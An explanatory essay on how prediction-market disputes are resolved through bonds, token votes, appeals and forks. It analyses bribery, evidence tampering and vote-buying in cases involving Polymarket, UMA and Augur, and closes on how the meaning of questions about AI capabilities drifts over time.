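The whole process takes four to six days if it reaches a vote. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and those who vote for a losing answer lose some of their stake, according to Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

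The new round in the third step stops one mistaken or malicious challenge from holding up a market for days. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the UMA Sports Oracle Smart Contracts* (2025), an audit of the contract behind some of Polymarket's sports markets, explains that after the first challenge, the contract sends UMA a new request and ignores any answer to the old one. UMA still has to settle the old request, but the outcome affects only the bonds. Nechepurenko's *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that a replacement proposal typically arrived within 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the version of the contract.

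On UMA, the second challenge normally costs no more than the first, even though the dispute moves from one proposer and one challenger to all of UMA's voters. On Reality.eth, the third bond would be at least four times the first. Under UMA's *UMIP-189*, the proposal that introduced Polymarket's current type of contract, a manager can raise the bond on a particular market up to a set maximum, but only before anyone has proposed an answer.

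Token holders don't always decide the outcome. ChainSecurity notes that administrators of Polymarket's sports contract can pause a game and settle it with any result they choose, so users have to trust them fully. Nechepurenko found similar powers in the code of Polymarket's other contracts, though the code doesn't show how often anyone has used them.

### Who may propose

On most Polymarket markets, only approved addresses can propose a resolution, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket still tells users in its instructions that anyone can. The contract rejects proposals from other addresses, according to UMA's *Proposing programmatically*. Polymarket can turn the restriction on or off for each market, so Nechepurenko doesn't assume that the markets in his data were all restricted or all open.

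UMA's token holders approved the change in August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals*. The first whitelist had about 40 addresses, which had made 96% of the proposals in the previous three months. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that those proposers had been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else.

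The bond should already have discouraged the less accurate group. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct proposal earns $5 and that somebody successfully challenges every mistake. Proposers who are right 99.7% of the time gain about $2.70 per proposal on average, while those who are right 85.8% of the time lose about $102. Some of the less accurate proposers must have overestimated their accuracy, and others may have wanted a particular answer because they had money in the market.

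To get on the list now, an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Newcomers can build a record on markets that don't use the list. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, Risk Labs, the company that develops UMA, has discretion over the list and updates it every month. The list had grown to 177 addresses by November 2025, and anyone could still challenge a proposal.

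According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% between August 2025 and the first month of the restriction. Comparing two months is a weak test because the mix of markets changes when the American football season starts in September. Still, the list probably contributed to declines this large.

The list helps less with vague questions, because five correct proposals about football scores can qualify an address to propose the answer to a question about AI. Also, "accuracy" can only mean agreement with the final ruling, so on borderline cases the list rewards people for predicting how UMA's voters will vote.

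### What a bond deters

Suppose a challenger risks a bond *b*, would win *w* from the other side's bond, and would also gain *G* on a trading position if the ruling changed. The challenge is worth making if the chance of success is greater than

*b* / (*b* + *w* + *G*)

A challenger with no position in the market needs a 50% chance of winning to break even if both bonds are equal and the winner takes the loser's. The real designs require a higher chance, because the challenger has to post the larger bond or because the system keeps part of what the loser forfeits.

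| Design | Bond at risk | Won from the other side | Chance needed with no position | Chance needed with $100,000 to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bonds, winner takes both | $750 | $750 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Reality.eth, first challenge to a $100 answer | $200 | $100 | 67% | 0.2% |
| Augur, first dispute of a $100 report | $200 | $80 | 71% | 0.2% |
| UMA, with the payouts of a 2025 dispute | $750 | $250 | 75% | 0.7% |

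A trader who stands to gain $100,000 can therefore profit on average from risking a $750 bond with less than a 1% chance of success. If the trader has to pay for both challenges that lead to a UMA vote, a 1.5% chance is enough.

Growing bonds can change this. On Reality.eth, the same trader needs roughly a 40% chance of winning for posting a $102,400 bond against a $51,200 one to be profitable, leaving aside any earlier bids. Raising that threshold to 50% requires a bond about twice what the trader stands to gain. But the people on the right side have to find that much money too, possibly within a day. Augur's pooling helps, but somebody still has to persuade strangers to contribute.

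A small fixed bond deters careless proposals and pointless challenges by people with nothing else at stake, but it hardly affects anyone with a large position. On a borderline question, it can also deter reasonable challenges. Someone with no position who thinks the ruling could go either way won't make a challenge that needs a 67% or 75% chance of success. The first plausible answer will then stand unless some trader would lose enough money from it to make a challenge worthwhile.

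### Forty bonds on one race

A dispute can cost far more than the market it concerns is worth. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute following Zelensky* describes a July 2025 market worth about $10,000 on a NASCAR race, with a separate contract for each driver. Denny Hamlin crossed the line first at 6:58 p.m. A minute later, a trader known as GeopoliticsWizard proposed answers for all 40 contracts, with a $750 bond on each. NASCAR inspected the cars and confirmed Hamlin's win at 8:26 p.m., and a minute after that, other users challenged all 40 proposals.

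The two sides had now posted $60,000 in bonds. UMA's voters ruled unanimously that the proposals had come too early, so the challengers received $40,000 and UMA kept $20,000, twice the size of the market. GeopoliticsWizard lost $30,000 despite naming the right winner. Each successful challenge earned $250 and would have lost $750 if it had failed. Since one argument decided all 40 challenges, the challengers had in effect made a single bet of $30,000 to win $10,000.

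There was a reason to wait, since NASCAR sometimes disqualifies a winner after inspection, as it did to Hamlin in 2022. But according to CryptoSlate, UMA's instructions required only an authoritative public source and didn't mention inspections. NASCAR had already confirmed the result by the time anyone objected, so the challenges didn't protect any traders from a wrong answer. If the usual reset applied, new proposals could settle the contracts while the vote decided only who got the old bonds.

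This was an easy forecasting question. Everyone agreed on who had won, and the only vague point was how early a result could be reported, which the market's traders had no reason to think about.

### Voting for what others will say

Kleros and UMA both reward voters for ending up on the winning side. Suppose that a voter earns *r* for matching the majority and loses *s* otherwise, and that *m* is the chance that the majority will say yes. Voting yes then earns more than voting no by an average of

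(2*m* − 1) × (*r* + *s*)

This is positive whenever *m* is above one half. Voters, like panel members paid for agreeing, therefore do best by voting the way they expect the others to vote, and their own opinions matter only as evidence of how the others will vote.

The scheme can still find the truth. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station. An answer that people expect each other to choose is a *focal point*, or Schelling point. When a question has an obvious true answer, that answer is usually the focal point. If a voter wants to match thousands of strangers on who won a race, the best strategy is to look up the result, because they will probably do the same.

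"As good as a professional" may have no such answer. On the translation question, some voters would expect others to go by the readers' preferences, and some would expect them to go by the serious errors. Others might expect a default vote of no because nobody has announced the event. Either yes or no would be a stable result if all voters expected it. The same applied to "permanent" in the $345 million dispute about peace with Iran that The Next Web reported.

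Voters in this position will look for anything that others can also see. A clarification from Polymarket, which tells voters to consider it, can settle the matter even for those who find the reading strained. The loudest argument on Discord may have the same effect, and the market price certainly can. Suppose the price implies a 90% chance of a yes ruling, and a voter's own reading, which matches the majority 80% of the time, points to no. Combining the two gives

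(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8)

or a 69% chance that the majority will say yes, so the voter should vote yes. But the price may be 90% only because traders were trying to predict the voters. Sealed votes don't help with this. They stop voters from copying one another's votes, but everyone has already read the same arguments and seen the same price.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

Paying voters to match each other also creates an opening for bribery. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the *P + epsilon* attack, which he credited to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

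Suppose 101 people vote with equal weight, and each voter in the majority earns $10. The correct answer is no, and everyone would normally vote no. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes yes, payable only if the majority votes no.

| | Most others vote no | Most others vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| You vote no | $10 | $0 |
| You vote yes | $11, from the briber | $10 |

Voting yes pays better in both columns. If all the voters reason this way, the majority votes yes and the briber pays nothing, because the bribe is due only when the majority votes no. Voters have to believe the promise, but on a blockchain the briber can lock the money in a contract that pays out automatically once the votes are public. At most 50 people can vote yes while the majority votes no, so $550 covers every possible claim.

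Making voters risk a stake raises the sum the briber has to lock up. If voters in the minority also lose $40, the briber has to promise $51 each, or $2,550 in all, but still pays nothing if the attack works.

Kota describes UMA as secure when buying a supermajority of its tokens costs more than an attacker could gain. The P + epsilon argument gives reason to doubt this comparison, because a briber only has to influence the votes of people who already own the tokens, and can return the locked money to its owner afterwards.

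A trader with money on no could counter the bribe by promising $11 to everyone who votes no if the majority votes yes. This would spoil the briber's plan but wouldn't restore honest voting. Voters would earn $11 in the minority and $10 in the majority, so the result would be close to a coin toss. At least one of the two bribers would have to pay, though, and that prospect makes the attack less attractive.

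Voters could also collect the bribe and still rule against the briber. In the version with no stakes, if exactly 50 vote yes and 51 vote no, they receive $1,060 in total, compared with $1,010 if everyone votes yes. But this requires almost perfect coordination among strangers, because if one person switches from no to yes, the briber gets the ruling they wanted.

A more practical objection is that voters own tokens whose price would fall if people stopped trusting the oracle. If a corrupt ruling cut the price by 10%, a voter with $10,000 in tokens would lose $1,000, far more than the bribe. But one vote rarely decides the result. If the chance that it will is 1%, the voter's expected loss from taking the bribe is only $10, about the same as the ordinary reward. Large holders have more reason to resist because they have more to lose and their votes are more likely to be decisive.

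### Appeals and forks as defences

Appeals make bribery harder. Kleros rewards or penalizes jurors in the early rounds according to the final ruling, so a juror who expects a larger jury to overturn a yes has a reason to vote no. The briber also needs enough money for the largest jury that might hear the case. With the same $10 reward and $40 stake, the sum needed to cover every claim grows from $51 for a jury of three to $1,581 for a jury of 63, which is still small compared with a $100,000 position. If jurors believe that the briber can afford the final round, the same argument for voting yes applies in that round, and earlier jurors have reason to vote yes too.

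A fork is a stronger defence because it lets traders, rather than the majority of voters, decide what a vote is worth. In an ordinary token vote, the majority's answer determines which voters get paid. After a fork on Augur, the price of a holder's REP depends on whether traders want to use the universe that holder chose. Peterson and colleagues expect traders to avoid a universe whose reporters have lied. Its tokens would then earn no fees and lose their value, even if most holders had moved there. A briber would have to compensate holders for that loss, so the bribe would no longer be free.

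The cost of an attack follows from this. For the wrong universe to win, the attacker has to move at least as much REP into it as honest holders move into the right one. Let *V* be the market value of all REP, *S* the share that honest holders move, and *f* the fraction of its price that a token keeps in the wrong universe. The attack then costs at least

*V* × *S* × (1 − *f*)

Peterson and colleagues assume that tokens in the wrong universe become worthless and that honest holders move half of all REP. They also assume the attacker could capture all the money in Augur's open markets, plus half that amount from outside bets that copy Augur's results. Under these assumptions, the attacker loses money if all REP together is worth more than three times the money in Augur's own markets. Augur's target is five times, and its fees rise automatically when the value of REP falls below that.

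The assumption that *f* is zero is doubtful for a vague question, because traders can avoid the false universe only if they agree on which one is false. If a token in the attacker's favoured universe would keep 60% of its price, REP has to be worth seven and a half times the money in the markets. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the Tradesports missile contract as an example. On Augur, some holders would have chosen the universe where North Korea had launched a missile, and others the one where the contract's conditions had not been met. Both sets of tokens might have kept some value, in which case Augur would have split its currency without settling what the question meant.

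Augur tested its fork publicly in 2026. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article, describes a "Moon Fork" over a market tied to NASA's Artemis II mission, with two months for holders to move their tokens. An earlier report, The Defiant's *REP jumps 50 in a week*, shows that the idea was to deliberately test the system's economic security. The foundation that oversees Augur's development supported the idea but said it wouldn't take part. The trial can show whether holders notice the fork and move their tokens in time. It is less informative about vague questions, because NASA missions are very well documented.

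The same foundation has also proposed that the new system create and auction fresh REP after a fork, so that an attacker who had bought enough tokens to win would have to buy control a second time, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. This would make an attack more expensive, but honest holders would still need to agree on what was true.

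### The translation question on Reality.eth and UMA

The first person to answer on Reality.eth might say yes, post a $100 bond and link to the 104 to 96 result. Suppose a reader with no position thinks the arbitrator has a 60% chance of saying no. That isn't enough to justify a $200 challenge, so the question could resolve yes even though the arbitrator would probably have disagreed. If a trader had $10,000 on no, the bidding would continue until one side gave up or paid for arbitration. A literary translator serving as arbitrator would then probably rule no because of the serious errors.

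On Polymarket, an approved proposer would probably propose an answer first, two challenges would follow if traders had enough at stake, and UMA's token holders would then vote. They could also choose a 50–50 payout, which Nechepurenko lists as a possible outcome. A no ruling seems most likely, because the yes side has no announcement to point to and voters who can't tell how others will vote may settle on the answer that means nothing has happened yet. But the yes side could easily quote the readers' preferences, and a single clarification from Polymarket could change the result. A forecaster should put *q*, the chance of a yes ruling on this borderline evidence, below one half but well above zero. If the criteria had asked only whether the AI made serious errors more often than the professional in a named study, voters could have looked up the 9 and the 3 and expected everyone else to do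 the same.

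## How contested resolutions are manipulated

A ruling is manipulated only if someone with a stake in the answer interferes with it, though traders often call a ruling manipulated when they only mean that it went against them. A resolver who misreads the criteria in good faith has made a mistake, and one who picks either side of a borderline case may have made no mistake at all. An employee who bets on a product's launch date using secret information may be breaking the law, but doesn't change the ruling. Nechepurenko also treats informed trading and manipulation as separate problems.

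A manipulator can change what happens, change the record of what happened, put pressure on the resolver, or become the resolver by acquiring votes.

### Changing the outcome

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds yes shares can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level just long enough to win.

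Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs that traders were doing this. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each window closed. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the orders didn't reflect real news. The researchers classed the 10% of windows with the largest late flows, about 1,600, as manipulated. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a large late flow went against it.

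They also identified 821 wallets, out of roughly 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. The researchers picked these wallets by their profits, so the list may include people who were just lucky.

A later rule change provides stronger evidence. From 14 August, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as much. Late pushes against the favourite then won no more often than in normal windows. The same method had picked out 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before Polymarket began changing the rule. They made $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some decline was likely anyway, because any list of recent winners includes some that were lucky, but luck can hardly explain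 a fall of more than 99%.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but Dai and colleagues found only a 7% rise in late order flow and no detectable effect on the price. Over fifteen minutes, ordinary trading usually moves the price further from its starting point, so a small push rarely decides the result.

The resolver made no mistake in any of these windows, because the price was on the reported side of the line at the moment that counted.

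### Changing the evidence

In November 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. It relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. According to the rules preserved in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, a particular intersection would count as captured if the map showed any part of it in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it.

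404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that a Russian advance appeared on ISW's map of Ukraine around the time a Polymarket market on the war resolved, and then vanished. ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November, and said it was gone before the next day's work began. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. ISW then removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher. ISW didn't confirm this, and its statement didn't mention betting. The timing is very suspicious, but the public evidence doesn't establish who made the edit or whether that person gained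 from it.

The wording made the market easy to cheat, because a few hours of red on a map counted as a permanent capture. The author could have required the red area to remain for two days, or required a second source. ISW has since begun marking its map to show when edits are under way and when the day's version is final, so a question could now accept only the final version. But ISW never agreed to settle bets and objects strongly to the use of its maps for betting, so it can't be expected to guard its work against bettors.

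### Influencing the resolver

*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, describes a dispute in which about $12 million depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media, which frequently reports such calls, never confirmed one. On 29 March the market's estimate of a yes began climbing and reached 96.5% without any fresh news of a conversation, apparently because a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then issued a clarification saying that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved no.

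Nobody has shown that either statement was dishonest. But a large voter could buy yes shares, announce a yes vote, and sell as the price rose, which would be profitable even if the market later resolved no. Polymarket's clarification had even more influence, so anyone who wants to change a ruling has good reason to lobby whoever writes such statements.

Coordinated lobbying is hard to prove. DL News found that prominent members of a trading chat had won thousands of dollars on disputed Polymarket markets and had rarely lost. One member denied wrongdoing and said people in the chat only discussed trading and regularly disagreed about outcomes. Skilled traders would also win often, so the members' record doesn't show whether they influenced the votes or predicted them well.

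### Becoming the resolver

In a token vote, someone who wants a particular ruling can acquire votes instead of persuading voters. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns the March 2025 market "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two countries hadn't reached a qualifying agreement when someone proposed resolving the market as yes. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters upheld it.

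Polymarket's disputed Trump-Ukraine market had drawn about $7 million in trading. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, roughly 25% of the votes. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented" and promised better monitoring, but refused refunds because the market had resolved according to its protocol. UMA said it was reviewing the case with Polymarket.

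Of the large Polymarket disputes, this one has the strongest case that the ruling was simply wrong. But the alleged holder couldn't have produced it alone. An answer needs 65% of the votes, so more than half of the other voting power must also have gone to yes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, suggests one explanation, that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly support a wrong answer. The case therefore probably involved influence over other voters as well as control of votes. It's unclear whether the holder acquired the tokens to win this market.

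### A suit and a permanent peace

In mid-2025, a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July drew $242 million in trading. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the first proposed answer was yes, but the final ruling after several disputes was no. One angry trader accused large UMA holders of ignoring a consensus of credible reporting and awarding themselves the money. UMA co-founder Hart Lambur replied that there was no evidence of manipulation, and The Defiant found no proof of it either.

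A menswear expert said Zelensky's outfit met the technical definition of a suit but most people wouldn't think of it as one. UMA's voters had also ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. An honest voter could therefore have voted no because of ordinary usage or the earlier ruling. More than 57% of the trading, or about $138 million, took place in the last six days, after the market should have been settled. By then anyone could see photographs of the outfit, and traders were betting on whether the voters would call it a suit.

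The 2026 dispute over peace between the United States and Iran also depended on one word, "permanent". The rule, quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, required an agreement to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or to signal a lasting end to them in some other way. Trading eventually reached $177 million for the 15 June deadline and $479 million across all deadlines, according to Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?*. The final ruling for 15 June was yes.

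A trader who had lost about $2,300 calculated that the seven largest holders controlled 50.3% of the votes and had all voted yes. Critics also said that some voters seemed to have bets in the market. Polymarket didn't respond to Calcalist's request for comment.

Before voting ended, The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power had backed yes. If both figures are roughly right, about 98% of the votes from holders outside the largest seven were also for yes, so it is hard to argue that those seven imposed a ruling on everyone else. However, UMA pays voters for matching the majority, so smaller holders may have followed the large ones or the market price. Near-unanimity in such a vote is much weaker evidence than it would be among people who had each read the memorandum and had no reason to copy anyone.

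### Voters with bets on the answer

UMA's token holders can vote on disputes over their own bets, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. The newspaper compared blockchain records of votes with Polymarket accounts. Chepkova (2026) summarises the results in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*: at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer in roughly one in five disputes, and the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. ReadOn, in *Strange Judges*, reports more than 300 disputes over the past year in which a voter had a stake.

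These figures could understate the problem, because they miss voters who trade from a separate, unconnected wallet. They could also overstate it, because one small holder with a $20 bet is enough to put a dispute in the "one in five", and the published figures don't show how often voters with bets changed a ruling.

In the Barron's investigation, Devor found a much higher rate in a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a UMA vote. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet, and the vote always matched the bet. Even with the wide margin of error for a sample of 50, the true share is about 60% or more, so chance can't explain the gap between this rate and one in five. The two investigations covered different periods and probably linked wallets to accounts in different ways.

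The perfect match between votes and bets is weak evidence of manipulation. Someone who honestly believes the rules require a "No" resolution will buy "No" shares and then vote "No", and a corrupt voter who owns "No" shares will vote the same way. Better evidence would come from comparing voters who have a stake with voters who have none but made similar arguments in earlier disputes, or from finding people who changed their reading of a rule after buying shares.

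Polymarket responds that voters lose part of their stake if they vote incorrectly, which discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome whatever their other interests. Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any result. That may be true of the vote counts, but a holder who argues in public can also change how others vote.

A former committee member at UMA.rocks, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on disputes while holding positions in them. UMA.rocks pools tokens and casts about 8% of the votes. It had removed Scout after allegations of manipulation, and Scout denied wrongdoing. According to ReadOn, Scout defended the practice by saying that voters with no money at stake spend five minutes at most on research. This argument has some merit, but a bet mainly gives a person a reason to look for evidence on one side. Arbitration uses that motive by letting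 interested parties argue the case while somebody else decides it.

### The cost of corrupting a vote

UMA's main answer to worries about dishonest voters is that corruption shouldn't pay. UMA's documentation sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. An attacker needs a majority to force a wrong ruling, so the cost of corruption is the price of 51% of the tokens that vote.
2. The most an attacker can gain is the total that all the open contracts would pay to someone who could dictate their answers.
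3. If the possible gain gets too close to the cost, UMA raises its fees and uses the money to buy and destroy tokens, which should make the remaining ones more expensive.
4. As long as the cost stays higher than the gain, a rational attacker has no reason to try.

With a 51% threshold, the tokens used to vote must together be worth about twice the possible gain. According to the documentation, token holders have to monitor both amounts themselves.

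They don't seem to have kept the required margin. CryptoSlate quotes a calculation from March 2025 that 51% of all UMA tokens were worth $63 million, while Polymarket held $120 million of traders' money. Devor reported that by May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth only about $46 million.

Comparing these totals exaggerates the danger, because no single trader could win all the money on Polymarket. Nechepurenko warns against treating *open interest*, the total value of active positions, as the amount an attacker could gain. Liu and colleagues use it only as an upper limit on the gain in each market. For 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, they compared open interest with the value of 65% of the tokens then staked. The staked tokens were worth less than the open interest in only 24 markets (0.8%). This may understate the risk somewhat, because one attacker could corrupt several markets at once.

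The calculation has a deeper problem, which an invented example can show. Suppose the right answer is clearly no, and an attacker buys 5 million yes shares at 10 cents each. A yes ruling would bring a profit of $4.5 million. UMA tokens cost $1, honest holders will cast 20 million votes for no, and an answer needs 65%. If honest voters cast *H* votes and the threshold is *t*, the attacker needs

*H* × *t* / (1 − *t*)

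tokens, which comes to 37.1 million. Spending $37.1 million to gain $4.5 million looks absurd. But the attacker still owns the tokens after the vote and can sell them. The real cost is only the value they lose, which is $7.4 million if the scandal cuts their price by 20%. The attack then loses $2.9 million, but it would be profitable if the price fell by less than about 12%.

| Situation | Tokens needed | Value lost on them | Net result |
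|---|---|---|---|
| The example above, with a 20% fall in price | 37.1 million | $7.4 million | −$2.9 million |
| Only 10 million honest votes | 18.6 million | $3.7 million | +$0.8 million |
| The attacker already owns 10 million of the 20 million votes | 18.6 million, including those 10 million | $3.7 million | +$0.8 million |
| The attacker also stands to gain $4 million elsewhere | 37.1 million | $7.4 million | +$1.1 million |
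| Borderline case: honest votes split evenly, yes shares cost 50 cents, tokens lose 5% | 8.6 million | $0.4 million | +$2.1 million |

The table leaves out the risk that the attack fails and the higher prices that someone buying millions of tokens would have to pay. It shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

### Testing the premises

Tokens protect a market only if their owners vote. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes on the minerals market, only about 20 million tokens took part, out of a total supply that Devor's prices imply is about 90 million. An attacker therefore has to outvote a fairly small group rather than buy half of all tokens, though honest holders who noticed the attack could still vote.

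Holdings are also concentrated. In October 2025 *SoK* found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the largest thirteen held more than 65%, enough to pass an answer without anyone else. During the Iran dispute, The Next Web reported that nine wallets held half of the voting power. But one person can own several wallets, and a wallet belonging to a pool such as UMA.rocks can represent many small holders. Large holders also lose the most if the token collapses, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. Still, the assumption that an attacker must buy control on the open market fails if a few existing holders can agree on how to vote.

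The gain from manipulating a ruling is hard for outsiders to measure. UMA's calculation counts only contracts that report to it, so it omits private bets that copy Polymarket's result and other benefits of a ruling, such as a headline that a company's AI is as good as a professional translator. If a successful attack lowered the token's price, the next attack would also be cheaper.

An attacker can also bribe voters without owning any tokens. UMA's *Known issues* lists bribery as a threat to the protocol's economic guarantee, and a P + epsilon bribe may cost the briber nothing if it works.

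The argument is weakest in borderline cases, because the token's price falls only if holders and traders conclude that the vote was dishonest. In the suit market, a large token holder could have voted for whichever outcome they held shares in, yes or no, and quoted the same menswear expert either way. Neither vote would have given the public much reason to lose confidence in UMA.

UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that 98.6% of requests to its system settle without a dispute, and takes this as evidence that honesty pays. Disputes are rarer still on Polymarket, where *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,334 among about 2.1 million proposals, or 0.2%. But most of those proposals concerned questions with obvious answers, so they are weak evidence of how people vote when the answer is unclear.

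Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, argues that disputed cases often have no focal point, since the parties would otherwise have settled. Even if there is one, it may reflect a shared prejudice or mistake. This describes the suit market well but is too pessimistic about disputes in general. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes ended in a ruling that someone had proposed an answer too early, which is usually a much simpler question.

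Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer after the vote. Anyone could request a review by posting a bond, and voters who had backed a plainly wrong answer would lose their stake, part of which would compensate the traders they had harmed. The original ruling would stand. This would support the premise that corrupt voters lose money, at least where the reviewer can identify a correct answer. Liu and colleagues say that their model doesn't cover ambiguous markets, because nobody can fairly punish voters when there is no correct answer.

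### When a developer controls the event

The outcomes of AI questions are unusually easy to interfere with, because a developer decides when to release a system, who may test it and what to announce. A trader who moves the price of Bitcoin has to spend money and leaves a trail of orders, whereas a company that delays a launch from 31 December to 2 January can give several ordinary reasons, some of which will usually be true.

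A large developer has little reason to rearrange a launch for a small market, but an individual employee might. Suppose an engineer holds 50,000 "no" shares, bought at 20 cents each, on whether a score will appear by Friday. Delaying the upload until Monday would earn the engineer $40,000. ReadOn reports that OpenAI has fired an employee for trading on internal information. That is a different offence from delaying an upload, but the case shows that developers can't assume their staff stay out of these markets.

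It is easier to manipulate a question toward a no than toward a yes. If the question requires a public demonstration, a developer can refuse access to its best model or never pay for the study. A yes requires either a capable system or flattering evidence, though such evidence isn't very difficult to produce. Suppose readers would prefer an AI's translation to an average professional's only 47% of the time. A single study of 200 passages would still have about a 22% chance of finding that they prefer the AI's at least half the time. The developer could raise that chance to about 71%, without falsifying any data, by running five such studies and publishing only the best.

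A question's author can guard against this by accepting only studies whose design and sample size were public before anyone saw the results. The author can also count a score on a website only if it stays up for a week, so that a brief or mistaken entry doesn't count. Averaging, which worked for the Bitcoin contract, doesn't protect a question about a release date, because the developer can hold back the whole system.

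Developers can also influence whoever resolves the question by offering a judge early access to a model, funding an evaluator's research or employing the experts whose opinions the criteria require. Even without a bribe, a judge who relies on a company for access to unreleased models may find it uncomfortable to rule that its latest model fell short.

### How exposed each resolver is

Every resolver is vulnerable to a changed outcome or false evidence, since even an honest resolver will rule yes if the map they rely on has been doctored to show a yes. A judge, panel or arbitrator can refuse to count evidence that its publisher has disowned, but only if the criteria leave room for that. The Myrnohrad rules left very little room. Adding a sentence that excludes any source withdrawn or corrected within a week would give any of these resolvers the authority to ignore such evidence.

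A single judge is the easiest to bribe. To reverse the decision of a five-member panel, a briber must switch three votes if the panel is unanimous but only one if it is split 3–2. Bribing an arbitrator is riskier because arbitrators must follow disclosure rules and issue a written award.

Token voters are the only ones in this group who can buy their voting power. They can do so without approaching anyone or giving a name, and they can still bet on the market. But their votes and many of their bets appear on a public blockchain, so two newspapers could investigate them without anybody's cooperation. Reporters can't do the same for the private investments of a judge or panel member, so the lack of similar findings about them is not evidence that they are less corrupt.

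The panel ruled no on the translation question by 3–2, so an attacker would need to win over only one member to change the result. A corrupt arbitrator would have to justify a yes ruling in writing, despite nine serious errors when the limit was three. A judge on Manifold or a token holder with a large bet on yes could cite the readers' preference for the AI, and nobody could tell that decision from an honest one.

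## Changes of meaning between asking and resolving

Forecasters can get an unfair ruling even if nobody cheats, because the words of a question may change meaning before someone resolves it. This *interpretive drift* happens when the public starts using a word differently, the site clarifies or edits its rules, or a new resolver reads the same rules differently. A site can promise not to change its rules, but it can't stop people from changing their minds about what "intelligent" means.

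### Does a feat stop being intelligent once a machine does it?

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling a feat intelligent as soon as a machine manages it, a pattern they call the *AI effect*. Alan Turing came close to describing it in a 1948 report, where he wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends partly on our own state of mind, and that we are less tempted to see it in behaviour we can explain. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the idea as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

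People often misquote Tesler as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, which is a different claim. Reading printed text and planning routes were once AI research, then became ordinary products with their own names. People stopped calling them AI, but didn't necessarily raise their standard for intelligence.

Chess provides better evidence because the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated his view beforehand. In 1979 he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

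Hofstadter may simply have been right to change his mind. He had believed that great chess was a reliable sign of general ability, and he learned that he was wrong when Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, which was all it could do. His idea of intelligence could have stayed the same throughout.

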